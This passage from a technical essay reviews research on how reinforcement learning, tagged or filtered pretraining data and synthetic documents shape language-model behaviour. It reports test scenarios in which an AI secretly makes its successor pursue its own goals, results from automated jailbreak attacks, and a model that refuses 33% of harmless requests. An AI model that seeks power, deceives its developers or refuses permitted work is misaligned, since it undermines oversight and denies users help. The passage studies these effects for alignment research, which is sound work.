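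Long runs can also change what the KL penalty measures. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), extending a run sometimes made programming scores drop sharply, or made divergence from the reference model jump while progress stalled. The researchers responded by resetting the optimiser's state and making the current model the new reference, so the penalty no longer measured divergence from the previous reference.

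Each reset lets the tilts accumulate. In the earlier example, the bathroom calculation had a prior of 10⁻¹² and a reward 1 higher than that of ordinary good answers. With β at 0.25, each ideal round multiplies its odds relative to those answers by e⁴, or about 55. After six rounds it would be more common than they are. Resets loosen the limit set by the penalty but not the one set by sampling, since the calculation would still have to be sampled during training first.

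### Setting the prior by hand

Clay and colleagues tested the effect of the prior by changing it. They chose a line about a box of chocolates from the film *Forrest Gump* and measured how often four models produced it. They then used supervised fine-tuning to make one copy of each model that produced the line more often and another that almost never did. They trained every version by reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, given only when the whole line appeared.

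The table gives the percentage of 10,000 samples with the line, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Prior raised | Unmodified | Prior lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 → 100.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8 → 99.6 | 3.52 → 99.9 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0 → 98.7 | 0.48 → 10.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0 → 92.5 | 0.31 → 0.71 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

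A model that initially produced the line in 3.52% of attempts made little progress for about 40 steps, then learned it almost perfectly. Another that started at 0.48% reached only 10%, partly because it had fewer successes to learn from. A group of eight attempts contains at least one success about 25% of the time at the higher starting rate and 4% of the time at the lower one. The second model was also smaller, but it learned the line easily when its starting rate was 14%, so size was not the main obstacle.

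The researchers then tried a dense reward, which gives partial credit. The reward was higher when fewer single-character changes were needed to turn the model's text into the line. This raised Qwen3-1.7B from 0.48% to 48.8% and Qwen2-1.5B from 0.31% to 7.0%.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and one AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of integers from −100 to 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression splits into two factors, which give 67 and 51 solutions. Both counts include x = y = 0, so the answer is 117. For the dense reward, a larger model checked each attempt for five steps of the solution and gave more credit for the later ones. The table gives the percentage of 128 attempts that were correct.

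| Version of the model | Before reinforcement learning | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior raised | 26.6 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| Unmodified | 3.92 | 10.2 | 92.2 |
| Prior lowered | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Dense rewards made a big difference. Clay and colleagues conclude that they can teach behaviour with "vanishing support in the base model", but their results do not support a claim that strong. The two behaviours started with success rates of 0.48% and 3.92%. Even at the lower rate, a model has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts, so with a budget of that size both behaviours were already in the accessible support. Every version that started at 0.00% also ended at 0.00%, even with dense rewards.

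The dense reward for the AIME problem also contained much of the solution. The researchers wrote its five steps for this one problem, which brings the method closer to teaching by demonstration. Even so, the unmodified model found valid solutions that differed from the one used to raise the prior. The version with the lowered prior also learned something, as its average reward rose to about 0.6. The scheme gives a reward of 0.6 for answering 118, which results from counting x = y = 0 twice, so the model may have relearned everything except the final correction.

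Partial credit also helped a model with 0.8 billion weights learn a more practical task, answering questions with a search tool (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026). In every matched comparison, two partial-credit schemes each gave better results than rewarding only exact answers, even when the researchers counted only exact answers as correct.

### Missing skills and missing combinations

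Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that determining what reinforcement learning adds requires first measuring the starting model. The paper measures full-solution support, which is how readily the model produces complete correct solutions, and primitive coverage, which is how well it performs each necessary step in isolation.

If the model can reliably perform the individual steps and often completes a solution, training is in the amplification regime. If it can perform the steps but almost never completes a solution, it is composition-limited and may need practice at combining steps, training that starts with easier problems, or rewards for partial progress. If it can't perform some of the steps, it is acquisition-limited and needs new training data.

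Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Applying F and then G to 52718 gives 57185. Each problem needed two to four operations, including at least one F and one G. Three small models received different supervised training and then the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table gives the percentage of 150 new problems that each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, before and after reinforcement learning.

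| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 3.3 → 37.6 | 2.0 → 24.2 | 9.3 → 55.1 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50.0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18.0 → 48.2 | 63.3 → 99.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89.3 → 100 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |

All three models performed F and G almost perfectly after learning them separately, but two of them gained nothing from reinforcement learning. With a hundred examples of combined operations, those two did gain from it. In several cases the models then solved many problems that they had previously failed in all 64 attempts, so reinforcement learning had done more than improve their first attempts.

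Qu checked the training problems and found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning began. Those few successes in 128,000 attempts were enough for Gemma to learn from, because a method that works on one of these problems works on the others. Gemma had seemed to learn without any earlier successes because a test on separate problems missed them.

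The measure of single skills did less well. Models that had learned F and then 300 combinations scored close to zero when asked to perform G alone, even though they used G correctly in some longer solutions. Qu concedes that no one has yet shown that primitive coverage improves predictions beyond full-solution support. The models and the task are also very small, and real mathematics rarely divides into such clear steps.

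### What the experiments jointly support

These results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards needs the model to succeed occasionally on the training problems, or at least to earn partial credit. On those problems, it amplifies abilities the model already has. Yuan et al. and Abdulsalam et al. found that these strengthened abilities can carry over to problems the starting model almost never solved. Training can therefore add the ability to solve one set of problems by drawing out an existing ability on another set.

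Whether the whole process counts as amplification depends on how broadly the behaviour is described. If the behaviour is using one function's output as another's input, the model trained by Yuan and colleagues could probably already do it sometimes, and training made it more reliable. Under a narrower description, solving the hardest problems they tested, the behaviour was outside the accessible support until training brought it in. The narrower description is more useful to a developer who wants to know which problems a model can solve.

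The minimum prior varies with the number of attempts, the reward and the variety of problems. In the experiments, a rate of 3.5% was enough for the film line, but 3.9% was not enough for the AIME problem with the same kind of reward. Gemma needed far less because its training problems shared a method.

Most of the evidence that post-training creates new abilities comes from artificial tasks, because only those tasks let researchers be confident that the combinations of skills being tested were absent from pretraining. On standard mathematics tests, the evidence is stronger for amplification of existing abilities. However, a base model can already solve many of the problems in those tests, so they are poorly suited to detecting new abilities.

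### Measuring before and after training

To tell which case applies, a developer should first fix the sampling budget and run the starting model on both the training problems and a separate set. Ruling out rare successes requires many samples. A developer needs about 30,000 failures in a row to be 95% confident that a success rate is below one in 10,000. Someone should also read a sample of the correct answers, as Yue and colleagues did, to see how many were guesses.

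The starting model also needs a good prompt. In the experiments described earlier, two opening tokens sometimes improved results as much as reinforcement learning did, so a model that seems unable to solve a problem may only need a different opening.

If complete solutions never appear, Qu suggests testing the steps separately by giving the model each intermediate result and naming the next operation. Another test is to give the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measure how often it finishes. If the model can perform every step but finishes only with this help, it has trouble combining the steps. If it fails at individual steps, it probably needs more data, though G shows that such tests can miss a skill.

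After training, the developer should repeat the sampling with the same budget and compare the results problem by problem. A large rise in pass@1 with little change in pass@k at large k indicates elicitation. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) counts the boundary as moved when the trained model solves problems that the starting model left unsolved with the same large budget. Chance alone will produce some of these, so the developer should also count the problems that only the starting model solved. A small budget can mislead, since a model with a 2% success rate on a problem fails all eight of its attempts 85% of the time.

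The comparison should include rejection fine-tuning, which trains the starting model on its own correct answers. If that produces the same improvement, reinforcement learning probably just selected those answers.

Few reports of improvement include all these measurements. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 122 billion weights on 363 office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. Its pass@1 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of work on software projects, rose by 5.8 points. The office tasks supplied no coding solutions, so the model must have learned its programming earlier. After the training, the model ran formal tests in nearly twice as many of its attempts. Better working habits could have made it more reliable on repairs it already managed occasionally, or let it complete repairs it had never managed.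 Running the original model many times on the newly solved problems would help distinguish these two effects.

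## Changing the pretraining data

Every method so far starts from a prior that pretraining has already set. Developers can also change that prior by labelling, removing or adding pretraining text. Under the tilting formula, the change should carry through to the finished model. If new data make good answers about cleaners ten times as common relative to harmful ones, the trained model's odds of giving a good answer rather than a harmful one also rise tenfold, on top of whatever the reward adds.

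Changing the pretraining data is expensive. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) estimate that a complete training run for a model with 6.9 billion weights takes about 20,000 hours of processor time, or $35,000, and leading models are far larger. Anyone who already has a base model would therefore want to know whether new data still work when added near the end of pretraining.

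### Labelling good and bad text

The invented heading about household safety worked as a prompt because such headings usually appear above good answers. Conditional training puts a more dependable cue into the training data. Korbak and colleagues used this technique in their 2023 pretraining experiments, but it existed before then.

A program scores each sentence of the corpus, or each line if the text is code. It places a "good" tag before every segment that reaches a chosen threshold and a "bad" tag before the rest. Training then uses the ordinary loss on the tagged text, which means maximising

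log P(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …)

where xᵢ is a segment and cᵢ is its tag. To use the model, developers begin its text with the good tag and so sample from P(x | good).

The bad text stays in the corpus, so the model can still learn facts and language from it. Averaged over both tags, the model's predictions match the corpus as before, but the tag now separates kinds of text that ordinary pretraining mixes together. If a classifier flags 95% of the harmful answers about cleaners and, by mistake, 5% of the others, the harmful share under the good tag falls from 8% to 0.46%. The share of good answers rises only from 2% to 2.2%, because indifferent answers mostly keep the good tag too. A developer who wants helpful answers would have to give the good tag only to those.

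Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million weights on 3.3 billion tokens, with three separate aims: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal information and following a style guide for Python code. The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with tagging. The tagged models did about as well as ordinary ones on general language tests but worse on programming problems. They were also still far from safe, since their scores for bad text kept rising through all ten rounds when another model searched for prompts that would produce it.

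The same experiments also applied exponential tilting directly to the data. If each segment's loss is multiplied by exp(R/β), the ideal model is the corpus distribution tilted by the reward, which is also the target of reward training. In practice, this weighting barely reduced undesirable text and considerably reduced general ability. Deleting the worst documents worked much better and was usually the best alternative to tagging, though on two of the three tasks it moved the model's general writing furthest from that of a much more capable model.

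Tagging also worked better when it started earlier. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 when ordinary pretraining covered the first half of the tokens and 0.0023 when it covered the first nine-tenths. Starting earlier also meant training on more tagged text, so the improvement could come from the timing, the amount or both.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined tags with several other changes in a model with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite unsafe passages to explain the harm. For example, a web page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. They turned the most harmful passages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into moral lessons. Unlike the good tag, their tag marks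 potentially unsafe text, so they steer the model away from it with a search procedure that picks continuations after which the model is unlikely to produce the tag.

Together these measures cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%, so we can infer little about the effect of the tag alone. Some of the improvement probably came from the model refusing too much. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that the finished model refused 33% of harmless requests in tests of needless refusal. When they gave its base model their own post-training instead, it refused 17%, but more attacks succeeded.

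### Removing dangerous knowledge

Another reason to delete text is to keep a model from acquiring certain knowledge at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They measured the effect with questions about related topics that were harmless enough to publish.

The researchers used a language model to extract keywords from 24,453 biology documents, then searched the pretraining corpus for documents containing at least two of them. More than 90% of documents did not and needed no further checks. A small classifier could then read the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The whole filter used less than 1% of the compute needed for training. In the main stage of pretraining, however, the researchers preferred to delete too much rather than too little, so they removed every flagged document, about 8.4%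 of documents. They used the classifier only in one version of the midtraining data.

The filtered models, with 6.9 billion weights, scored no better than chance when the test assessed each possible answer separately, and they showed no loss of general ability. Results were less clear-cut when the models were given all four options at once, partly because the options can contain clues to the answer. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and the filtered models still did somewhat better than chance on the rest.

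This kind of filtering removes the knowledge from the accessible support, so a better prompt or a hundred more samples won't recover it. The filtered models also withstood up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the missing subject, over ten times as much as models with post-training safeguards. But a developer who discovers the problem after pretraining has to pretrain a new model, because the existing one has already been trained on the text.

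However, when a prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the activations that dangerous text produces, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology documents during midtraining, on the theory that a misinformed model would be even safer than an uninformed one. This gave no convincing benefit, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the test, perhaps by teaching them how such questions usually work.

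Filtering works less well for the question about cleaners, because the warning and the dangerous suggestion name the same chemicals. Suppose a keyword list removes 90% of the good answers, 90% of the harmful ones, and 10% of the indifferent ones. The harmful share drops from 8% to about 1%, but the good share also drops, from 2% to 0.24%. The model has become less dangerous, but there are still four harmful answers for every good one, so this is not amplification as defined here.

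### Keeping some toxic text

Deleting rude text may even be counterproductive if the aim is polite behaviour. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo with one billion weights on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus posts from 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. The base models generally became more toxic as the share of 4chan posts rose. But steering also became more effective, and the steered models were least toxic when the share was 10%.

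The table shows average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. The last column shows the loss on ordinary web text, which rises when a treatment makes the model worse at predicting text in general.

| Pretraining data and later treatment | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
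| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Clean, supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 |
| Clean, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| 10% 4chan, supervised fine-tuning | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

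The lowest toxicity scores come with a large increase in loss, so it is fairer to compare treatments that result in similar losses. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one have losses of 2.85 and 2.88. The 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen, at 8 against 20, but slightly more toxic on the other set. The DPO results are more persuasive, since the 4chan model is less toxic on both sets and the loss hardly differs. The toxic data helped supervised fine-tuning very little. The benefit therefore depends a lot on what developers do after pretraining, and without any treatment the 4chan base model is more toxic than the clean one.

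Li and colleagues also compared the method with two ways of labelling toxicity in the pretraining text. One added a sentence to the start of each post stating whether the post was toxic. The score on ToxiGen then fell to 19.0, but the score on Real Toxicity Prompts stayed at 30.1.

The proposed explanation concerns the directions that steering uses. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap, and steering one feature also moves others. Li and colleagues define a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other:

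Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j other than i

where each v is a direction of length one. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with some harmless feature, removing 10 units of toxicity also shifts that feature by 8. In a tiny model with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data started out more entangled than the others. Its entanglement fell towards their level as the researchers added more examples of it. They did not measure entanglement in Olmo itself. There they found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from the activations of the model trained with 25% 4chan text, which fits the explanation without confirming it.

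They also tested an automated attack that searches for text that will make a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one. The difference is 15 prompts out of 200, which could easily be chance.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest how these findings fit with their own. They distinguish knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus, from propensities such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, which require no precise knowledge. A model can't work out an obscure laboratory result from the rest of its training data, but it can probably work out how to insult someone. Filtering would then work for knowledge, but filtering out examples of bad behaviour would only make the model harder to steer away from it. They present this as speculation. Their tests of filtered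 models from Maini and colleagues offer some support, since filtering harmful text did not reliably make those models harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. Still, the experiments differ in size, training data and later treatment, and none filtered both knowledge and a propensity from the same corpus.

### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Pretraining data might be unusually unhelpful for teaching a model how to behave as an AI, because much writing about AI describes systems that deceive or overpower people. A model asked to continue text as an AI might continue it as one of those systems would. The persona selection model makes a similar prediction. Tice and colleagues tested the idea by training 6.9-billion-weight models on different amounts of text about AI.

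Their test has 4,174 questions, each with an acceptable action and a misaligned one that would give the AI more power or freedom. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it pursue the developers' goals or secretly pursue the AI's own. A Claude model wrote 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety and the other 1,503 from a textbook. For each of the article and podcast questions, several models wrote thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation, such as news reports, research papers and film summaries. In one collection the AI behaves well, often after considering the alternative, and in the other it behaves badly. The researchers did not generate documents for the textbook questions.

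One model received neither collection. Two others received one collection each, at about 1% of their training tokens, throughout pretraining and midtraining. A fourth was trained on data with most text about AI removed, which meant deleting about 9% of the corpus. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, first for the base models and then after identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with no system prompt.

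| Pretraining data | Base, article questions | Base, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Doing both reduced the base model's rate on article questions further, to 4%, but that advantage disappeared after post-training. The filtered model may have learned little about what an AI would do. On questions about narcissism and similar traits, its answers were closer to random guessing than the ordinary model's.

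These results allow a rough check of the tilting formula. The added documents multiplied the base model's odds of an acceptable choice by about 8. If post-training had applied the same tilt to every model, that factor would have stayed the same. It fell to between 3.5 and 4.9, depending on the system prompt, so a good part of the change to the prior lasted. The check is rough because the figures are averages over many questions, and because supervised fine-tuning pulls every model towards the same examples instead of applying a fixed reward.

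Post-training also made the model with good examples slightly worse, from 9% to 13% on article questions. Tice and colleagues suspect this happened because the safety examples in post-training were mostly about users' harmful requests, not about an AI seeking power.

The result for the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI is harder to explain. After post-training, it made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model with every system prompt the researchers tried. They suggest that bad behaviour a model has learned well is easier to train away, as Li and colleagues found with toxicity. But when they added the same kind of documents only in midtraining or just after it, the post-trained models made misaligned choices 45% to 46% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary model. The first model's misalignment rate had also fallen sharply at the start of midtraining, while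 it was still being trained on documents about misbehaving AI. The researchers found no obvious error in the set-up that would explain this. Each condition had only one training run, so it seems unwise to rely much on the result.

### Are the test questions too similar to the documents?

The obvious criticism is that the training documents describe the test situations. The improvement was just as large on the textbook questions, which partly addresses this. But those questions are only a partly independent test, because the same model wrote them, they use the same two-option format, and they cover many of the same worries about AI.

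Other results suggest that the similarity matters. Tice and colleagues rewrote old novels to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, and used about 880 million tokens of these stories in midtraining. The stories worked much less well than the targeted documents. The researchers concede that the targeted documents' resemblance to the test may be the main reason, although most of the words in the stories also go to plot and scenery. The targeted documents barely affected broader traits such as extraversion, and they did not protect against emergent misalignment. All four models gave extreme answers after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sporting advice.

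Olmo 3 with seven billion weights, post-trained by its own developers, was not trained on these documents. Without a system prompt, it made misaligned choices 15% of the time, close to the 13% that Tice and colleagues achieved. Its training was longer and more elaborate than that of their models. Ordinary development can evidently reach similar scores on this test, though the documents might have improved Olmo 3 as well.

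The documents reduced general ability somewhat. Average scores on seven benchmarks fell by two to four percentage points, and the model that received the documents throughout dropped from 66% to 55% on a test of physical common sense. Writing the documents was cheap, at about $500 per billion tokens.

### Giving the assistant a voice during pretraining

The documents in that study describe what AI systems do. Minder and colleagues instead insert comments in the future assistant's voice. They start with a constitution, as in Constitutional AI. A language model reads the beginning of a web document and writes a short first-person reflection on it, citing any relevant articles of the constitution. A program inserts the reflection at a random point in the document, after a special token that marks the assistant as the speaker.

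About 10% of documents received a reflection. Measured in tokens, half of this text was everything that a classifier had rated harmful, and the other half was a random sample of harmless text, included so that the assistant would not comment only on harmful documents. Reflections average 53 tokens and added only about 0.55% to the corpus. The model trains on both the document and the reflection, so it learns what people write and what the assistant character thinks of it. The special token works much like the good tag in conditional training, except that it identifies a speaker instead of a level of quality.

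On this account, the method creates a persona that the corpus did not contain, giving post-training something better to amplify. The largest models had three billion weights and were trained on 500 billion tokens. After identical post-training, models trained with reflections from the start followed the constitution better than ordinary models and models trained on filtered data. They also did better on moral dilemmas that training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers that the trial results for a life-saving drug are fabricated and must decide whether to report it. The models with early reflections chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. They ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other models favoured learning and creativity.

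The researchers had to score these tests by comparing the probabilities a model gave to each option, because models this small often hedge or refuse when asked to write freely. The tests therefore measure which option a model favors, not what it would do in a long task.

The improvement on dilemmas depended on post-training that matched the character. Minder and colleagues rewrote the answers in 300,000 example conversations so that the assistant spoke in the same manner as the reflections. When they used the original answers instead, most of the extra benefit on dilemmas disappeared. How well the model followed the constitution and resisted attacks depended much less on the match. Using the same special token in post-training made little difference, so the content and style of the answers matter more than the token. Minder and colleagues call this connection between the reflections and post-training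 "persona binding".

Another experiment gives more direct evidence that the assistant draws on the earlier reflections. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then tested models on prompts that should call for it. A model without the early reflections had never seen the article and never cited it. The model with them cited it 21% as often as it did after full post-training.

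The details of the reflections also mattered, at least in models with 1.7 billion weights. Models trained on third-person comments or plain summaries of the document followed the constitution only about as well as an ordinary model. Reflections on both harmful and harmless documents worked better than reflections on only one kind.

### Early or late in pretraining

Tice and colleagues conclude that adding documents only in midtraining gives most of the benefit, whereas Minder and colleagues find that reflections added late in training have little effect on a model's values. The table shows Tice and colleagues' timing results for documents about well-behaved AI, as percentages of misaligned choices on article questions. The models were again tested after post-training, without a system prompt.

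| When the documents were added | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 45 | 35 |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9 | 13 |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6 | 24 |
| A short extra stage after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 1 | 15 |

The conclusion is right for base models, where adding a tenth as many documents late worked even better than adding them throughout. It holds less well after post-training. Midtraining alone gave 49% of the improvement that came from adding documents throughout when there was no system prompt, and 81% when the system prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The short extra stage gave 91% and almost 100% in the same two cases, so earlier is not always better here. Documents made up half of that last stage, compared with about 1% of midtraining, and the high concentration may matter as much as the timing.

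Minder and colleagues control more carefully for the amount of data. Their early and late models learned from the same reflections and had the same post-training. The early model did better by 19 points on the risky choices in dilemmas and by 14 points on the harder questions about the constitution. Late reflections were no better than none on dilemmas, but they worked at least as well as early ones against attempts to get harmful answers.

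The control is imperfect because the late model trained on the original documents during pretraining, then saw them again as context in midtraining but trained only on the reflections. In a smaller experiment, early reflections lost most of their effect on constitution questions when the model was not trained on the harmful documents around them. Part of the gap may come from training on each document and its reflection together, rather than from timing.

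The two studies also tested different things. The documents by Tice and colleagues describe what an AI should do in particular situations, and the test questions cover those situations or closely related ones. The dilemmas used by Minder and colleagues require a model to apply general values to cases that the reflections did not cover. Late data could well be enough for the narrower task and for refusing harmful requests, but not for applying general values to new cases. Late documents cut the base models' misaligned choices on the textbook questions to 4% or less, so this explanation holds for those questions only if they count as closely related to the situations in the documents.

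Size is unlikely to explain the disagreement. In the smaller experiment by Minder and colleagues, which trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, the early model led by only about four points on dilemmas, so the advantage of starting early grew with scale. But Tice and colleagues used larger models than those in either experiment and still found late documents effective.

Swapping the materials would be a better test. If the documents by Tice and colleagues also improved choices in the drug-trial dilemma when added late, the case for starting at the beginning of pretraining would be much weaker. Until someone runs that test, a developer with an existing base model has good reason to try the late stage first. It used one billion tokens, about 0.2% of the number the model had already been trained on, and half of those were repeats from midtraining.

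## Training on text written by other models

Xiao ends the essay in The Gradient with a warning about using models to train other models. Developers can apply any of the five families of methods repeatedly, using each fine-tuned student as the teacher for the next. After several rounds, it gets hard to tell where a particular prior came from, including an unwanted one. For example, language models wrote the documents about well-behaved AI, so a model trained on them could pick up those models' habits along with the behaviour the documents describe. Those habits may in turn have come from older models.

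### Generating, filtering and training

Distillation means training a student model to imitate a teacher. Usually the teacher answers a set of prompts, a program or an AI judge discards some of the answers, and the developer fine-tunes the student on the rest. If the filter keeps answer y with probability f(y), the ideal student is

q(y|x) = p_teacher(y|x) · f(y) / (a constant)

In the Bayesian reading of the tilting formula, a reviewer approves some of the base model's own answers. Distillation is similar, except that the answers come from another model and the student's own prior drops out of the formula. Distillation can therefore give the student new abilities as well as amplify those it already has. For example, training a smaller model on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 widened the range of problems it could solve.

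Errors pass to the student in the same way. If 5% of the teacher's answers are wrong and the filter removes four-fifths of those, about 1% of the training answers will be wrong. The filter can't detect these errors, so running it again on the student's answers won't find them.

A student model trained on a teacher model's text picks up the teacher's style more easily than its accuracy, as happened with Alpaca. This is partly because the student may know too little to justify the teacher's confident answers.

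### Small biases over many rounds

When each round of training starts from the previous round's model, the tilts multiply. In the question about cleaners, four mild rounds with β at 1 have the same ideal result as one round with β at 0.25.

| Rounds at β = 1 | Good | Indifferent | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 90.0% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 5.5% | 91.5% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 14.0% | 85.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 30.8% | 68.9% | 0.3% |
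| 4 | 54.8% | 45.1% | 0.07% |

A small bias in whatever selects the answers compounds in the same way. Suppose 5% of the good answers name a particular brand of cleaner, and the selector gives these an extra reward of 0.1. Their share of the good answers rises to 5.5% after one round, 12.5% after ten, 51% after 30 and 89% after 50. A developer who compared each model only with its predecessor would never see the share move by more than 2.5 points.

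The bias would not compound if every round measured its KL penalty from the original base model, because the target would stay the same.

### Curated retraining

People can cause the same compounding without intending to train anything. Some image generators show four pictures for each request, the user picks one, and the chosen pictures end up in datasets for later models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where this leads. In their model, a curator sees K outputs and picks output k with probability

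exp( r(x_k) ) / Σ exp( r(x_j) )

This is the Bradley–Terry formula extended from two options to K. The next model learns only from the chosen outputs. As K grows without limit, one round multiplies each output's probability by exp(r) and rescales, so t rounds give the same result as reward training with β = 1/t. With fewer options, each round changes the probabilities less, because no output's probability can grow by more than a factor of K. Choosing among four answers about cleaners would raise the share of good answers from 2% to 3.9% in the first round, compared with 5.5% in the table.

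The result assumes that every model fits its training data perfectly, that the curators' tastes never change and that the reward has an upper limit which the starting model can reach or approach. Under those conditions, the average of exp(r) rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(r), and the process stops only when every output has the same reward. If the starting model can already produce outputs with the highest reward, the process ends with the starting model conditioned on those outputs. In the cleaners example, every answer would be good. In theory, variety among equally good answers survives, but people probably rarely like two answers exactly equally.

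Ferbach and colleagues tried this with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, the generator made 50,000 images and a simulated curator kept 2,500. When the curator favoured aeroplanes, the generator collapsed to making aeroplanes within ten rounds. A less obvious bias appeared when the curator favoured any image that a classifier could label confidently. This reward wasn't tied to a particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the classes' shares of the generated images became more unequal.

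### Model collapse and real data

Model collapse is the degradation of models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output. Ferbach and colleagues credit two teams, led by Shumailov and Alemohammad, with first showing it in loops that used only synthetic data. It can happen even when nobody selects which outputs to train on, because samples are finite. If a kind of answer has a probability of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 answers will contain no examples of it 37% of the time. The next model then has no example to learn from and becomes less likely to write one, so rare material tends to disappear first. Shumailov and colleagues' 2024 paper became the standard reference for the danger of training on a web full of machine-written text.

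The main reply is that developers can keep the real data. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues and by Bertrand and colleagues in which combining synthetic data with real data avoids collapse. Bertrand and colleagues proved that a retraining loop without curation is stable if less than a third of the data is synthetic. Ferbach and colleagues extended the proof to larger shares, provided that the best available model matches the real data closely enough and the loop starts near that model.

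When outputs are curated, mixing in real data also limits how far preferences can shift the model. If the curator chooses among four outputs and 10% of each round's data is synthetic, the KL divergence from the real data never exceeds 0.41, by the paper's theorem. In the image experiment, when two-thirds of the mixture was real photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose and then levelled off.

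The same limit applies to improvements, because real data slows the drift towards the curator's preferences whether or not those preferences are good. If half of each round's data about cleaners comes from the original corpus and the other half is curated with the β = 1 tilt, the good share levels off at about 26% instead of approaching 100%, and the harmful share stays at 4.6%.

By 2026, training on model-written text is routine, but it differs from the closed loop assumed in early warnings about collapse. Olmo 3's midtraining, for example, combined synthetic instructions and reasoning with selected documents. Collapse is still possible if developers neglect the mixture, but controlling who selects the data is a harder problem. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data could not protect an image generator from curators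 who deliberately made bad choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) considers changing preferences. If people come to like what models produce, their preferences can drift along with the models and variety can collapse. The paper proposes a method for choosing which real data to add and how much, and tests it on images and on news text written by GPT-2.

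### Subliminal learning

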